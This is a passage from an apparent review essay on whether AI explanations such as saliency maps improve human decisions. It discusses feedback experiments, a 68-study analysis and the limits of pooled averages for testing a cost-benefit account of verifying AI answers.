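These experiments are the best evidence against the idea that feedback generally makes explanations useful, because random assignment removes the differences between studies that weaken the analysis by Berger and colleagues. However, they tested only one kind of task, predicting whether two people will want to meet again. Participants could not tell the answer from a chart of influential facts, so feedback could not teach them how to verify the AI's estimate. Feedback might have a different effect with explanations that people can check. The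 maze experiments do not test this, because Vasconcelos and colleagues withheld feedback from everyone during the test.

### What the average hides

*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) sorts the results of 68 user studies of saliency maps, or heatmaps, by task instead of averaging them. Some studies found benefits, but more found no effect, and a fair number found that people did worse. Benefits were less common when people judged the image itself than when they judged the AI, for instance by guessing its answer. This fits the earlier suspicion that substitute tasks make explanations look more useful than they are for real decisions.

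The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the method that produced the map made little difference. We would expect both if the maps mainly made people agree with the AI, since agreement helps only when the AI is usually right. In some studies, people did take the maps as a sign that the AI was correct and accepted its wrong predictions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* also notes that using the maps can add time and effort to a decision.

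Counting results can also mislead, because a small study may miss a real effect. When most small studies find no effect, that is weaker evidence against one than it appears.

Neither a count of positive results nor an average effect shows whether explanations help when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Suppose that in one experiment out of ten an explanation makes the answer much easier to check and raises accuracy by nine points, while in the other nine experiments it does nothing. The average gain is 0.9 points, the same as if explanations had raised accuracy by 0.9 points in every experiment. Finding out which tasks allow easy checking is worthwhile for a designer only in the first case, because in the second it hardly matters where the explanations go.

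About half of the variation among the 68 results Haag pooled was more than sampling error would produce. When Haag removed the five most unusual results, that share fell to 15%, but the pooled effect stayed almost the same, at 0.10. If a few large successes had been responsible for the average, removing them should have lowered it. The remaining results look more like a small effect in most cases than a mixture of large effects and no effect.

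But the mixture could hardly have appeared in this pool, because the 27 articles do not include the maze experiments and most of the evidence comes from feature attributions, which seldom let a person verify an answer without solving the task. The cost-benefit account predicts little or no gain from such explanations. An average near zero is consistent with that prediction, but also with the view that people ignore explanations, or that explanations merely make people more trusting. The pooled results are therefore a good guide to what the usual explanations achieve on the usual tasks, but they do little to show why.

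Sorting studies by kind of explanation does not solve this problem, because the kind is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check an answer. In Fok and Weld's examples, Einstein's birthplace and the praise in a film review are both highlighted words, but only the highlighted birthplace lets a reader check the answer quickly. To test the cost-benefit account, a meta-analyst would need people who do not know the results to rate how much work each explanation saves. The analyst would also need separate figures for how often participants accepted right answers and wrong ones.
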